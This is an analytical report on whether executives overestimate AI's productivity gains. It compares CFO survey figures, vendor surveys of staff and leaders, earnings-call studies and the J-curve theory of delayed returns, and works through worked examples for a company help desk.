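This is roughly the change in revenue per employee. If AI raises revenue by 2% and lets the company cut its staff by 1%, revenue per employee rises by about 3%.

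| Year | Average reported gain | Average implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

For 2025, then, the executives put the gain three times as high when asked directly. The gap appeared in all four broad sectors the researchers compared, and at both large and small companies. It was wider at companies that had paid for AI, which reported productivity growth 2.4 percentage points higher than companies that had not, although their implied gain was only 1.0 point higher.

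These averages come from a minority of companies. At least half of the executives reported no gain in output per worker for 2025, and at least three-quarters of the companies had an implied gain of zero or less. Between a tenth and a quarter had a positive implied gain, which is close to the 11% of companies that reported any change in sales per employee in *Firm Data on AI*. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from executives who said that each worker was producing more but that AI had changed neither revenue nor headcount. Half of the companies spent $2,000 or less on AI during the year, which is another reason to be cautious about large gains.

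### How a small gain becomes zero

Part of the gap could come from how the survey recorded answers. Executives chose from ranges such as "increased somewhat (1 to 5%)", and the researchers used the midpoint of each range and counted "little to no change" as zero.

Suppose the finance chief of a company with 500 employees and $100 million in sales believes that AI has raised output per worker by 2%. The finance chief also thinks AI brought in $800,000 of extra sales and let the company leave one help-desk job unfilled.

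| Question | Executive's belief | Answer chosen | Number used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Up 2% | Increased somewhat (1 to 5%) | 3% |
| Revenue | Up 0.8% | Little to no change | 0% |
| Employment | Down 0.2% | Little to no change | 0% |

The implied gain in the data is 0 − 0 = 0%, although the executive's own beliefs give 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1%. The real difference between the two estimates is one percentage point, but in the data it is three. If AI had brought in $1.2 million instead, the executive would have chosen "increased somewhat" for revenue, the implied gain would have been 3%, and the difference in the data would have been zero.

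Baslandze and colleagues tested whether using midpoints caused the gap by switching to the bottom of each range and then the top, which in the example would make the reported gain 1% and then 5%. The average reported gain stayed above the implied one both times. This test probably didn't change the zeros, because "little to no change" has no stated top or bottom. But small hidden gains can't easily explain the whole gap. If every company in the survey had gained another half a percentage point that the ranges missed, the average implied gain for 2025 would be 1.1%, still well below the reported 1.8%. Executives could also answer "little to no change" about output per worker, so the reported average misses small gains too.

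### Neither figure comes from the accounts

The implied gain is easy to mistake for a measurement, but it relies on executives' own estimates of how much of the change in revenue and staffing was due to AI, which no company's accounts record. Estrada (2026), in *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet*, wrongly told Fortune's readers that the researchers had calculated it from "actual revenue and employment data". The abstract of the researchers' paper encourages the confusion by contrasting "perceived" gains with "measured" ones. In a revised version from May 2026, with 734 executives and nearly the same results, Baslandze and colleagues still write of gains "implied by revenue and employment data".

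The same executives therefore gave two answers that don't match, and the survey doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The lower figure is also a guess, although executives probably know their sales and headcount better than their output per worker, which most companies don't record.

The two answers can also both be right, because output and revenue are different things. A company might produce 3% more but have to cut its prices by 3% to sell it, leaving revenue roughly flat. The researchers think most of the extra revenue is still to come, because in every sector the reported gain for 2025 is close to the implied gain for 2026. That match is weak support, since it compares executives' opinion of 2025 with their own forecast for 2026. John Graham, a Duke finance professor and one of the researchers, told Estrada that finance chiefs may be "just optimistic about all the potential", but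 he considers timing the main reason for the gap.

The gain executives report seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Firm Data on AI*, American executives asked about sales per employee put the gain at 0.24% over three years. The finance chiefs, asked at about the same time about output per worker, put it at 1.8% in a single year. The samples differ, but executives reported a smaller gain when the question was more directly about money.

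### Hours saved by executives and by staff

Executives report much larger gains when they describe their own working week. The most widely quoted comparison comes from Section, a company that sells AI training and software. For the January edition of *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), Section surveyed 5,000 office workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. Overall, 24% said AI saved them no time, 44% said it saved them less than four hours a week, and 14% said it saved them eight hours or more.

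The Wall Street Journal published the answers by rank, and Solis (2026) relays them in *CEOs Say AI Is Making Work More Efficient*. Among executives, 24% said AI saved them eight to twelve hours a week, and another 19% said more than twelve. Among staff who don't manage anyone, 40% said it saved them no time, and two-thirds said it saved them less than two hours. Only 2% of executives said AI saved them no time, according to Landymore in *Workers Say AI Is Useless*.

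Both groups were describing their own week, so the comparison doesn't show that executives overrate other people's gains. AI may help executives more, and there are good reasons to expect that.

First, many of the staff who save no time may not be using AI. About a quarter of Section's respondents never use it for work, and about a quarter save no time with it, so these may largely be the same people. However, EMARKETER's *Most employees using AI are saving less than half a workday* describes the figures on hours as covering only people who use AI. If that is right, the 40% reflects much worse on the tools. By contrast, 57% of executives use AI every day. In Section's press release for the same survey, *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren’t Using AI to Drive Business Value*, staff who don't manage anyone were also 48% less likely than executives to have access to AI tools and 54% less likely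 to receive training.

The gap is smaller among people who use AI regularly. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), which covered nearly 9,000 regular users, found that 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of frontline employees (office workers without a management role) saved at least eight hours a week. Among frontline employees in IT, the figure was 53%. These figures are probably too high for every group, because BCG is a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, and people who use a tool regularly tend to like it. But the 18-point gap between leaders and frontline employees is much smaller than the one in Section's survey.

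Executives' work may also suit AI better, as Landymore rather mockingly suggests. Someone who spends 24 hours a week reading reports, answering email and preparing talks would save six hours if AI cut that time by 25%. A technician who spends six hours a week on reading and writing, and the rest on finding and fixing faults, would save an hour and a half at the same rate. Both could report their savings accurately and still give very different figures.

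Even so, some of the executives' claims are hard to believe. In *Firm Data on AI*, only 7% of executives used AI for more than five hours in a typical week. Someone who saves eight hours by using AI for five has done 13 hours of work in five, or worked 2.6 times as fast. That is possible for some tasks, but 43% of Section's executives said they saved at least eight hours. Executives at large companies may be keener on AI than those at the average firm, and Section's sample may include more people who choose to answer long questionnaires about AI.

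The frontline staff in BCG's survey may have overestimated their savings too. An eight-hour saving is a fifth of a working week, while the best trials and national surveys found savings of 3% to 6%. The software developers in METR's first trial also thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People at every level seem to overestimate how much time AI saves them, and executives may stand out mainly because they use it more.

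Section's survey is less useful for judging help desks. Customer service ranked last of nine functions for skill with AI, with a typical time saving of zero, although the field studies of support staff found shorter chats. Many support departments may not have given staff an AI assistant, and those that have may build it into the chat window, where staff don't think of it as something they use.

### How well executives know what staff do with AI

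Executives' beliefs about their organisation are a better test of whether they overrate what AI does for other people. In the June edition of Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), a survey of 5,026 American office workers, 57% of top executives said AI was widely integrated into their company's work, compared with 18% of staff who don't manage anyone.

The staff's answer fits the rest of the survey better. Two-thirds of the office workers used AI at least once a week, but 61% used it to look things up, 16% used an AI agent or similar tool, and only 13% had set up an automated process. Section classed nearly three-quarters of them as "experimenters", who use AI for one-off tasks. An executive could reasonably conclude from the weekly figures that most people use AI, but weekly use alone doesn't make AI part of how the work gets done.

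Executives were also about twice as likely as other workers to think that people in their organisation felt positive about AI. Staff are unlikely to be wrong about this, since the question concerns their own feelings. In the survey, 82% of executives were excited about AI, compared with only 30% of non-managerial staff.

Section's January and June figures on mood are probably not comparable. Among staff who don't manage anyone, the share who were anxious or overwhelmed fell from 68% to 22%, while the share who were excited barely changed, from 32% to 30%. People are unlikely to have become so much calmer in a few months without also becoming more excited. Section probably made everyone choose between the two moods in January and offered a neutral answer in June.

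Asana, which sells software for organising work, found a similar split in Australia. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*, reported in October that Asana had asked 300 senior decision-makers and 700 office workers how well their organisation was putting AI to work. The executives' answers gave an average score of 75.2 out of 100, and the workers' gave 58.2. The gap was about 23 points in organisations with at least 1,000 employees and about 12 in smaller ones, which would make sense if executives lose sight of daily work as they get further from it. But 61% of the executives said leadership had full visibility into how teams use AI, and only 36% of the workers agreed.

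Neither Asana nor Section compared executives with their own staff. Asana sampled the two groups separately, and Section's respondents came from many companies, so the executives may work at places where AI has spread further. For example, people at companies with an ambitious AI programme may be more willing to answer a survey about it, especially executives who are proud of it. Asana's score also describes conditions such as training and how AI fits into daily work, not how much more people produce.

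Both companies sell products that could appeal to an executive who worries about being out of touch. Section offers a dashboard that tracks how well employees use AI, and its chief executive, Greg Shove, writes that there is "widespread delusion" in boardrooms. Asana argues that AI needs information about an organisation's goals, people and tasks, which its software stores. The direction of the gap is the same in both surveys and is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

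These surveys are fairly good evidence that executives overestimate how deeply their staff use AI, but none of them tested whether executives also overestimate how much their staff gain from it. To test that, a researcher would have to ask executives how many hours AI saves their employees, ask employees at the same companies the same question, and check both answers against a trial.

### When staff may be the ones who are wrong

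A disagreement between executives and staff doesn't show who is right. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist and one of the researchers on *Firm Data on AI*, thinks it's possible that employees know best and their bosses are too optimistic. But he finds it somewhat more persuasive that "employees probably don't see the full picture", as he said in a talk reported by Fortune (2026).

Bloom has a point about whole companies, because employees may not see all the gains. For example, a technician may not know that a chatbot is answering some of the requests that used to reach the help desk. Employees also have a reason to understate AI's benefits if they think large gains would lead to layoffs.

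The data in *Firm Data on AI* also don't fit the idea that executives overrate the gains. American workers reported about twice the past gain in sales per employee that American executives did, so executives were the more sceptical group on the question closest to the company's accounts. The great majority of executives reported no effect at all.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, many people also reported a gain for themselves but not for their company. An executive who saves a few hours a week and sees no change in the company's results can truthfully report both.

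### Optimism on earnings calls

Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues examined what managers said about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of the calls that US public companies usually hold every quarter to discuss their results with investors. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, reports that managers were consistently optimistic, but that their optimism had no significant relationship with their company's productivity.

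The researchers also analysed millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and the most critical theme was fear for jobs. Here they did find a strong link between more positive employee views of AI and higher company productivity.

Ma concludes that employees' hostility to AI lowers productivity, and that cutting jobs in the name of AI is therefore self-defeating. But productivity could also affect employees' attitudes. Staff at a company that is doing well have less reason to fear for their jobs, and a productive company may have chosen better tools and trained people to use them. Ma and colleagues did find that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after a company announced AI-related layoffs, but this doesn't show that low morale reduces output.

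The lack of a link between managers' optimism and productivity is also only weak evidence that executives overrate the gains. If nearly all managers are optimistic, their tone can't distinguish more productive companies from less productive ones. Still, the finding means that an investor or a board learns very little about a company's results from hearing its managers praise AI.

Managers on these calls are mostly predicting gains from AI, not reporting them. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 public American companies between 2000 and 2025. Its economists searched for sentences with words such as "efficiency", then had a language model judge whether each was about productivity, whether it mentioned AI, and whether it concerned the past, present or future. About 95% of the productivity sentences that mentioned AI referred to future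 gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others. The economists used a small model that must have misread some sentences, but random errors wouldn't produce such a lopsided result. By the end of 2025, about 15% of all productivity sentences mentioned AI.

The sentences that linked AI to productivity were also one-sided, with 95% describing productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the other sentences. So on earnings calls, executives rarely overstate what AI has achieved, because they rarely talk about it.

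### Forecasts that can be checked

Executives' forecasts of the gains from AI can't be checked yet, but they already disagree. The finance chiefs' answers imply that AI will raise revenue per employee by 1.8% in 2026 alone, while the American executives in *Firm Data on AI* expected 2.3% over three years. Both groups answered around the end of 2025. Both panels have a good record of forecasting sales, but neither has yet shown the same for the effects of AI. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that individual optimism may affect the answers.

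The Bank of England's panel of British companies has now answered the same questions twice, which allows the first real check on their forecasts. Between the two rounds, their estimate of the productivity gain from AI over the previous three years rose by about 0.2 percentage points. The three-year period had moved forward by about a year, so if AI contributed almost nothing in the year that dropped out, it added roughly 0.2 points in the latest one, about a third of the 0.6 points a year the companies had expected on average.

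This is a rough comparison between two sets of opinions. The companies may have expected most of the gain in the second or third year, in which case they are not yet behind. But after a slow first year, they raised their forecast by about half.

Executives are therefore more likely to be overrating AI's future gains than its past ones, though it will take another year or two of answers to confirm this. The finance chiefs' two answers suggest some overrating of past gains, but only by the minority of executives who claim any. A company deciding on a help-desk assistant should worry more about the savings its executives have written into next year's budget than about what they think AI has already done.

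## Why might executives overrate the gains?

Executives learn what AI does from using it themselves, what their staff tell them, usage figures, and business cases from vendors and managers. Any of these can make the gains look larger than they are. There is plenty of evidence that the information reaching executives is skewed, but much less on how far this skew changes their estimates.

### Judging AI by their own work

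Executives spend much of the day reading and writing, which suits AI. In the small timed test at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, Copilot sped up summaries but slowed down data analysis. An executive who mainly uses AI to summarise long reports may therefore overestimate how much it helps employees who do other work.

Executives also use AI more than their staff do. Gallup found that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of leaders used it frequently, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who don't manage anyone. The people executives work with most closely also tend to use it more than other staff. According to IT Pro's *Most executives have no idea how many employees are actually using AI*, research by the training company Multiverse found that 48% of middle managers used AI daily, compared with 20% of non-managers. An executive whose direct reports all use AI every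 day may not realise that most other staff don't.

A saved hour may also be worth more to an executive. In BCG's survey of regular users, 58% of frontline employees said they didn't put the time saved into more strategic work, compared with 36% of leaders. An executive who spends a saved hour with a customer might wrongly assume that a technician's is just as useful to the company.

Executives may also overlook the work caused by their own AI errors because other people do it. Platformer cites a CNBC report that at least 16% of workslop comes from people higher up. If a director sends out an AI-written plan with the wrong server names, a technician has to find the right ones. The director remembers finishing the plan quickly, and the technician may not want to mention the mistake.

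The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, because it shows that executives' experience of AI differs from their staff's but not that they generalise from it. The average executive in *Firm Data on AI* used AI for only 1.5 hours a week, which isn't much experience to generalise from. The American executives in that study also estimated a smaller past gain than workers did. Nor is it certain that executives and their staff use AI for different things. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) classed 49% of more than 100,000 Copilot chats as support for "cognitive work", such as analysis and problem-solving, and only 17% as producing work, but it didn't separate the chats by users' rank. A better test would be to ask executives at similar companies how much time AI saves their staff, and see whether those who use AI heavily give higher estimates.

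### What staff tell them

Employees may tell their managers that AI helps more than it does. In November, *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) described workers who felt pressured to use AI even when it slowed them down, and who lied about how much it had helped. If this is common, executives who ask their staff about AI will get overly favourable answers.

Other surveys have measured whether people exaggerate their AI use or skill. Visier, which sells software for analysing workforces, surveyed 1,000 American workers for a report released in September 2026. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45% felt under pressure to use AI tools. Their biggest worry, cited by 24%, was losing their jobs. Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, said that people are more likely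 to exaggerate if their employer requires AI use or if they feel it affects how the employer judges their performance.

In GoTo's survey, 60% of employees felt pressure to use AI to boost productivity whether or not the task called for it, according to Fast Company Middle East. In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* that bosses now treat AI as a matter for staff appraisals.

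Employees who exaggerate how much they use AI can lead executives to overrate the gains, even if they don't exaggerate the gains. For example, if technicians say they use the assistant every day but open it once a week, an executive who sees the team's good results may credit the assistant with work the technicians did without it.

Managers have the same problem with their own bosses. The research firm Futurum surveyed 775 technology leaders and practitioners for *The New AI Workforce*, and nearly a third of the leaders reported pressure to overstate AI's success. This evidence is more direct than the surveys of AI skills because it concerns results, though some of these leaders may have reported accurately despite the pressure.

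Executives can get too rosy a picture even if nobody lies. Suppose a company tries AI in ten teams. Three teams become 20% faster, four don't change, and three become 10% slower. The average gain is 3%:

(3 × 20% + 4 × 0% − 3 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 3%

If only the three successful teams present their results, executives will hear accurate figures showing a 20% gain.

Multiverse's research found that leaders and staff disagree about what staff do with AI. Petri's *Executives Overestimate How Much Employees Use AI at Work* and an IT Pro article report the figures.

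| Use of AI | Leaders who think staff do this | Staff who say they do |
|---|---|---|
| As part of daily work | 59% | 42% |
| Analysing data for decisions | 58% | 36% |
| Handing over whole tasks | 23% | 8% |

Leaders' largest relative error was about handing whole tasks to AI, which they thought was nearly three times as common as staff said it was. This is probably the most important of the three errors, because handing over a task should save more time than asking a chatbot for help. Multiverse sells AI training, so it has an interest in finding such a gap, but the Section and Asana surveys found gaps in the same direction.

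There is good evidence that leaders misjudge how staff use AI, but only suggestive evidence that they do so because staff exaggerate, and that this raises their estimates of the gains. Exaggeration seems to be falling. WalkMe, which sells software that guides people through other programs, surveyed 2,037 working Americans for its 2026 report. The share who admitted pretending to know AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3% in a year, according to Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026). If staff exaggeration were the main cause, executives' beliefs should by now be moving closer to what their staff report.

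### Counting use instead of results

Companies can count licences, prompts or lines of AI-written code much more easily than they can measure what they gain from them. A software dashboard can show how many people opened an assistant this week, but measuring the time they saved requires a comparison with similar work done without it. An executive who sees use rising every month may infer that productivity is rising too.

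Targets make the counts even less informative, because staff respond to the target. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told the podcast host John Collison in August 2025 that he had bought AI coding tools for all the company's engineers, then heard that it would take months for even half of them to start using the tools. He told the engineers to sign up by the end of the week and held a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as having just come back from a trip, and he fired the rest. After that, engineers had a strong reason to sign up whether or not they found the tools useful, so the number with an account is weak evidence of the tools' value.

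Other developers seem to have reacted in a similar way. Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, reported in October that most developers feared losing their jobs if they didn't use AI. A help desk could easily create the same problem. If it requires technicians to use the assistant on 80% of tickets, they can solve a ticket themselves and then open the assistant for a few seconds. The desk would meet its target, but each of those tickets would take slightly longer.

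Spending is just as poor a guide to the gains. According to the Miami Herald, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months without shipping a usable feature. It is hard to believe that a company of Uber's size got nothing usable from the money, but the amount it spent doesn't show whether it did. AI suppliers often charge by the amount of text a model processes, so an agent that repeats steps without finishing a task can cost more than one that completes it.

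Even accurate counts can overstate the gain. Kwa estimated that total output at Anthropic had risen much less than the amount of code. In office work, people may use AI mostly to polish work that was already good enough. Kusch, discussing a survey of workers with CIO Dive, said employees now have "better presentations than I've ever seen" but doubted that this matters to the business.

Usage figures are clearly a bad measure of results, but the idea that executives mistake them for results is conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. The website State of AI describes an April 2026 survey of 2,400 people by Writer, which sells AI software to companies, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Three-quarters of the executives called their own AI strategy performative. Executives who say that are unlikely to take adoption figures as proof of a gain.

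### Business cases made of minutes

Before a company buys an AI tool, someone usually has to estimate what it will earn. A common method is to multiply the time saved by what that time costs:

claimed benefit = number of staff × hours saved per person × hourly pay

In BCG's survey, 42% of frontline employees who regularly use AI said it saved them at least eight hours a week. BCG did not use this figure to calculate a return on investment, but a manager could easily put it into this formula. Suppose a company buys 100 licences at $50 a month each, or $60,000 a year, for staff who cost $30 an hour and work 48 weeks a year. Each row in the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds a less generous one.

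| Assumption | Yearly benefit | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people save eight hours a week | $1,152,000 | 1,820% |
| Only 42% of users save eight hours, and the rest save nothing | $484,000 | 706% |
| Only 40 of the 100 people use the tool regularly | $194,000 | 223% |
| Only 42% of the saved time goes into more valuable work | $81,000 | 35% |

The 42% in the last row is the share of frontline employees in BCG's survey who put saved time into more strategic work. The return falls from 1,820% to 35% even though the tool's price and quality stay the same. Some of the adjustments are too harsh, since people who save less than eight hours still save something, and extra routine work can be valuable. But the eight hours are self-reported, and trials have measured much less. At the 1.3 hours per licence in the Copilot trial, the benefit would be $187,000, close to the figure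 in the third row.

The licence's low price also makes such calculations nearly always look good. A licence at $600 a year costs as much as 20 hours of work at $30 an hour, so the tool appears to pay for itself if it saves each person 25 minutes a week. Almost any survey will produce a higher figure. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that a saved hour is worth an hour's pay, which is true only if the company uses the time to cut costs or sell more.

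Licences are also only part of the cost. If the company spent another $60,000 on training staff and connecting the tool to its systems, the benefit in the last row would fall about a third short of the total cost.

The number of hours often comes from a pilot, which can add bias because managers pick willing or capable people to try a new tool. This happened at the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, where simply comparing staff who had the assistant with those who didn't would have overstated the gain by more than half.

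Companies also tend to start with the easiest work. Alibaba, for example, gave its AI agent only simple, standard problems. A manager who applied the saving on those problems to the whole support centre would be assuming that the agent could save as much on harder problems, which Alibaba never gave it.

This is the best-supported explanation for inflated forecasts. The arithmetic shows how the method goes wrong, and the field studies show that its assumptions often fail. Nobody seems to know how many executives rely on the method, but one who does could budget for a large saving next year without being optimistic about AI.

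### Reasons to sound confident

Executives of public companies have to explain their AI spending to investors. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that announcements of AI investment and of job cuts attributed to AI have risen together. They argue that managers who have invested heavily face pressure to show a financial return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to produce one.

The pattern is weak evidence for this. Companies have talked about AI more and more since 2022, so both kinds of announcement would probably have risen even if neither caused the other. The researchers also found that some companies laid people off before spending heavily on AI, to free up money for it. Those layoffs are not evidence of how much work AI can do.

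Companies may also blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, said in Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work* (2026) that AI was mainly an excuse for layoffs with other causes. AI is a more flattering explanation than falling sales or overhiring. In a survey by his firm, 95% of chief executives expected to make layoffs because of AI within five years.

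So far the cuts have been smaller than companies predicted. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, two-thirds of respondents in 2026 reported little or no AI-related change in total employment over the previous year. An executive who reads about a rival's AI layoffs might still conclude that the rival has found a way to profit from AI and that their own company is falling behind.

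Executives may also exaggerate to each other. In a survey by Pluralsight, which sells technology training, 91% of top executives admitted overstating their knowledge of AI, compared with 79% of professionals overall (*AI Skill Exaggeration*, 2025). Executives who discuss AI at a conference may each leave thinking the others are further ahead.

Executives may also overrate the gains because they have already spent money on the tools. Someone who persuaded the board to buy 10,000 licences would be reluctant to report that few people use them. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the surveys of executives tests it.

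There is good evidence that pressure to sound confident explains what executives say in public. The idea that it also explains what they believe is conjecture, and the central-bank surveys count against it. Executives have no investors to impress when they answer those surveys, and the great majority report no effect. Many of them probably know that the public story is more hopeful than their companies' accounts.

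### Overconfidence in forecasts

Research on forecasting suggests that executives are too sure of their predictions. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used ten years of surveys in which American finance chiefs predicted the return on the stock market over the coming year. The finance chiefs also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the actual return. It fell inside their range only 36% of the time. Those who were overconfident about the stock market were also overconfident about their own companies. (Graham is also one of the researchers on the CFO Survey's study of AI.)

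Overconfidence in a guess can explain why executives commit large sums on the basis of it, but it can't explain why the guess would be too high. A finance chief who is certain that AI will raise productivity by between 2.5% and 3.5% may turn out to be wrong in either direction.

Using AI might make executives' forecasts more optimistic. In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders described an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then discussed the question with colleagues, the other half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone predicted again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their predictions were worse than those of the people who had talked to each other.

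The experiment covered one stock over one month, so it may show only that ChatGPT was too hopeful about Nvidia at the time. A chatbot can also write a persuasive case for almost any forecast, and a colleague is more likely to object. Executives who use AI to draft a plan for buying more AI may have this problem, but that is conjecture, because the experiment didn't test predictions of AI's effect on a company.

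### Executives who underrate AI

Some executives probably underrate the gains instead. In *Firm Data on AI*, 28% of executives didn't use AI in a typical week. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023, got a made-up policy from it and never went back would have a poor idea of current tools. An executive who read in 2025 that AI made expert developers 19% slower might also not know that the later trial pointed towards a gain. This is conjecture, because the surveys don't record which tools executives are judging.

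There is better evidence that managers distrust work they know AI helped with. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI*, describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers, a doctoral student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors knew whether an employee had used AI and decided whether to trust the employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of the employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. A supervisor with this prejudice would undervalue a good AI-assisted report.

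Employees seem to expect this reaction. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 48.8% of employees said they hid their use of AI at work to avoid judgment, as did 53.4% of top executives (Fortune, 2025). Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* also found that over half of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. Some may hide it because they are breaking the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for using unapproved AI tools, although 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved.

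If employees hide their AI use when it goes well, executives will mostly notice AI when it goes badly. They can easily recognise a clumsy message full of stock phrases, but they will take a good one for the employee's own work. Tangermann relays a Business Insider report about the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written messages from internal communications after staff sent her so many obvious ones. She had no way to count the ones she didn't notice, though she may well have been right about those she did.

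People can also exaggerate their AI use to some listeners and hide it from others. Among the youngest workers in WalkMe's 2025 survey, 28.4% exaggerated their use to some people and 13.5% played it down to others. A technician might tell the IT director that the company's official assistant is a great help, then fix most faults with an unapproved personal ChatGPT account. The director would overrate the assistant and underrate ChatGPT, and could renew the assistant and block ChatGPT as a result.

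## Are the missing returns only delayed?

Executives who expect large gains from AI may be right but early. Companies sometimes need years to learn how to use a new technology, and until then their accounts may show no return on the spending. Computers are the standard example. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, and some of the research that Baslandze and colleagues review links the pickup to companies that had reorganised production around the new technology.

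The pickup didn't last. According to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, American output per hour grew 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 but has grown only 1.6% a year since.

Factories also took a long time to benefit from electricity. Rinehart (2026) described the delay in testimony to the US Senate in June, drawing on the economic historian Paul David. Owners had arranged their factories around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts. To get the full benefit of electric power, they had to redesign those factories, and they did little experimenting until after 1914–17. Similarly, a help desk that adds an AI assistant but otherwise handles tickets as before may not benefit much until it changes how it works.

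### How an investment can look like a loss

Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the customer-support study, proposed a theory of these delays with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a major new technology, a company has to train people, redesign procedures and tidy its data. This work is an investment that brings returns over several years, but accountants treat most of it as an everyday cost and statisticians mostly leave it out of output, so the same staff appear to produce less while the company is doing it. Once the returns arrive, measured productivity climbs above its old level, and its path over time looks roughly like a J.

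Suppose the company with 500 employees and $100 million in sales reorganises around AI. Preparation takes the time of 20 full-time employees in the first year and 10 in the second. Everyone else does their normal work, producing no more than before in the first year, 1% more in the second, 4% more in the third and 6% more in the fourth.

| Year | Employees busy with preparation | Sales per employee | Change from before AI | Change if preparation counted as output |
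|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $192,000 | −4% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | $198,000 | −1% | +1% |
| 3 | 0 | $208,000 | +4% | +4% |
| 4 | 0 | $212,000 | +6% | +6% |

After two years the company has lost about $5 million in sales, and a board that stopped the project then would call it a failure. After four years it is about $5 million ahead. The last column values the preparation at what the employees doing it would otherwise have produced, and by that measure productivity never fell.

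The error later reverses. Economists often prefer total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, so that output gained by buying more machines doesn't count as efficiency. They subtract the contribution of recorded capital, but nobody recorded the $6 million of preparation as capital, so in years three and four the return on it looks like pure efficiency.

### Signs of a delay

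The most direct evidence comes from American manufacturers. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on them from 2017 and 2021. Businesses that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and older businesses lost the most. About a third of those businesses' losses came from giving up structured ways of managing production. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time.

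That is the J-curve pattern, but the faster growth is among businesses that survived, so it leaves out any that failed partly because of an unsuccessful AI project. Industrial AI also often requires new robots and a rearranged production line, while an office assistant needs little more than a subscription, so both the dip and the later climb could be much smaller in office work.

The CFO Survey points to a delay of about a year. The gain finance chiefs reported for 2025 roughly equals the one implied by their revenue and staffing answers for 2026. In the transcript of a Richmond Fed podcast, *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), John Graham explained that a company might spend the first half of 2026 training staff and replacing old processes, produce more in the second half, and not sell the extra output until 2027. The researchers' later column, *AI, productivity, and work* (Baslandze,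 Edwards and colleagues), connects the gap between reported and implied gains to the J-curve. If a one-year delay explains the whole gap, the implied gain should reach about 1.8% for 2026 and about 3% for 2027.

The survey has not yet shown whether those gains are arriving, because it includes questions about AI only in some quarters. In March the Richmond Fed (2026) reported that companies still expected larger gains. Its second-quarter results, in *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026), included no figures on AI.

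Every wave does include questions about total revenue, prices and staffing, which allows a crude check. The figures are in that release and in the first-quarter one, *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). In three surveys between November 2025 and June 2026, the median forecasts for 2026 were for revenue to grow by 5.0%, employment by 1.6% or 1.7%, and prices by 3.0% to 3.5%. That leaves almost no growth in revenue per employee after inflation, and this hardly changed from one survey to the next. The forecasts cover everything that affects a company, so AI could be adding 1.8% while something else offsets it, but they show no sign that this growth is accelerating.

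### Better and cheaper tools

The other argument for patience is that most of the evidence concerns old tools. The software company's assistant ran on GPT-3, the Copilot trial began in 2023, and the Danish pay records stop in December 2024. Those tools mainly suggested text. The best agents can now repair most of the faults in a test on running business applications, and METR's trials of developers, which first found a slowdown, now find a probable speed-up.

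*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a November 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.38 per incident in the IT diagnosis test. If the whole improvement were passed on in the price, the same diagnosis would cost about $1.80 after one year and $0.60 after two. Ten minutes of a technician's time costs $5 at $30 an hour, so a diagnosis that wasn't worth buying for a ten-minute ticket would become clearly worth buying.

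Prices may not fall that fast, because they also depend on hardware. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, found that AI-driven demand had been pushing some prices up for two years.

Better tools cast most doubt on findings that depended on what the model could do, such as METR's 19% slowdown and Gartner's failure rates for automatic repair. The savings of 3% to 6% of the working week came from assistants that helped with email and summaries, so those figures could be too low for people who now hand whole tasks to an agent. The finding that the best support staff gained nothing is also less certain, because an agent that finishes a task can save an expert time without teaching the expert anything.

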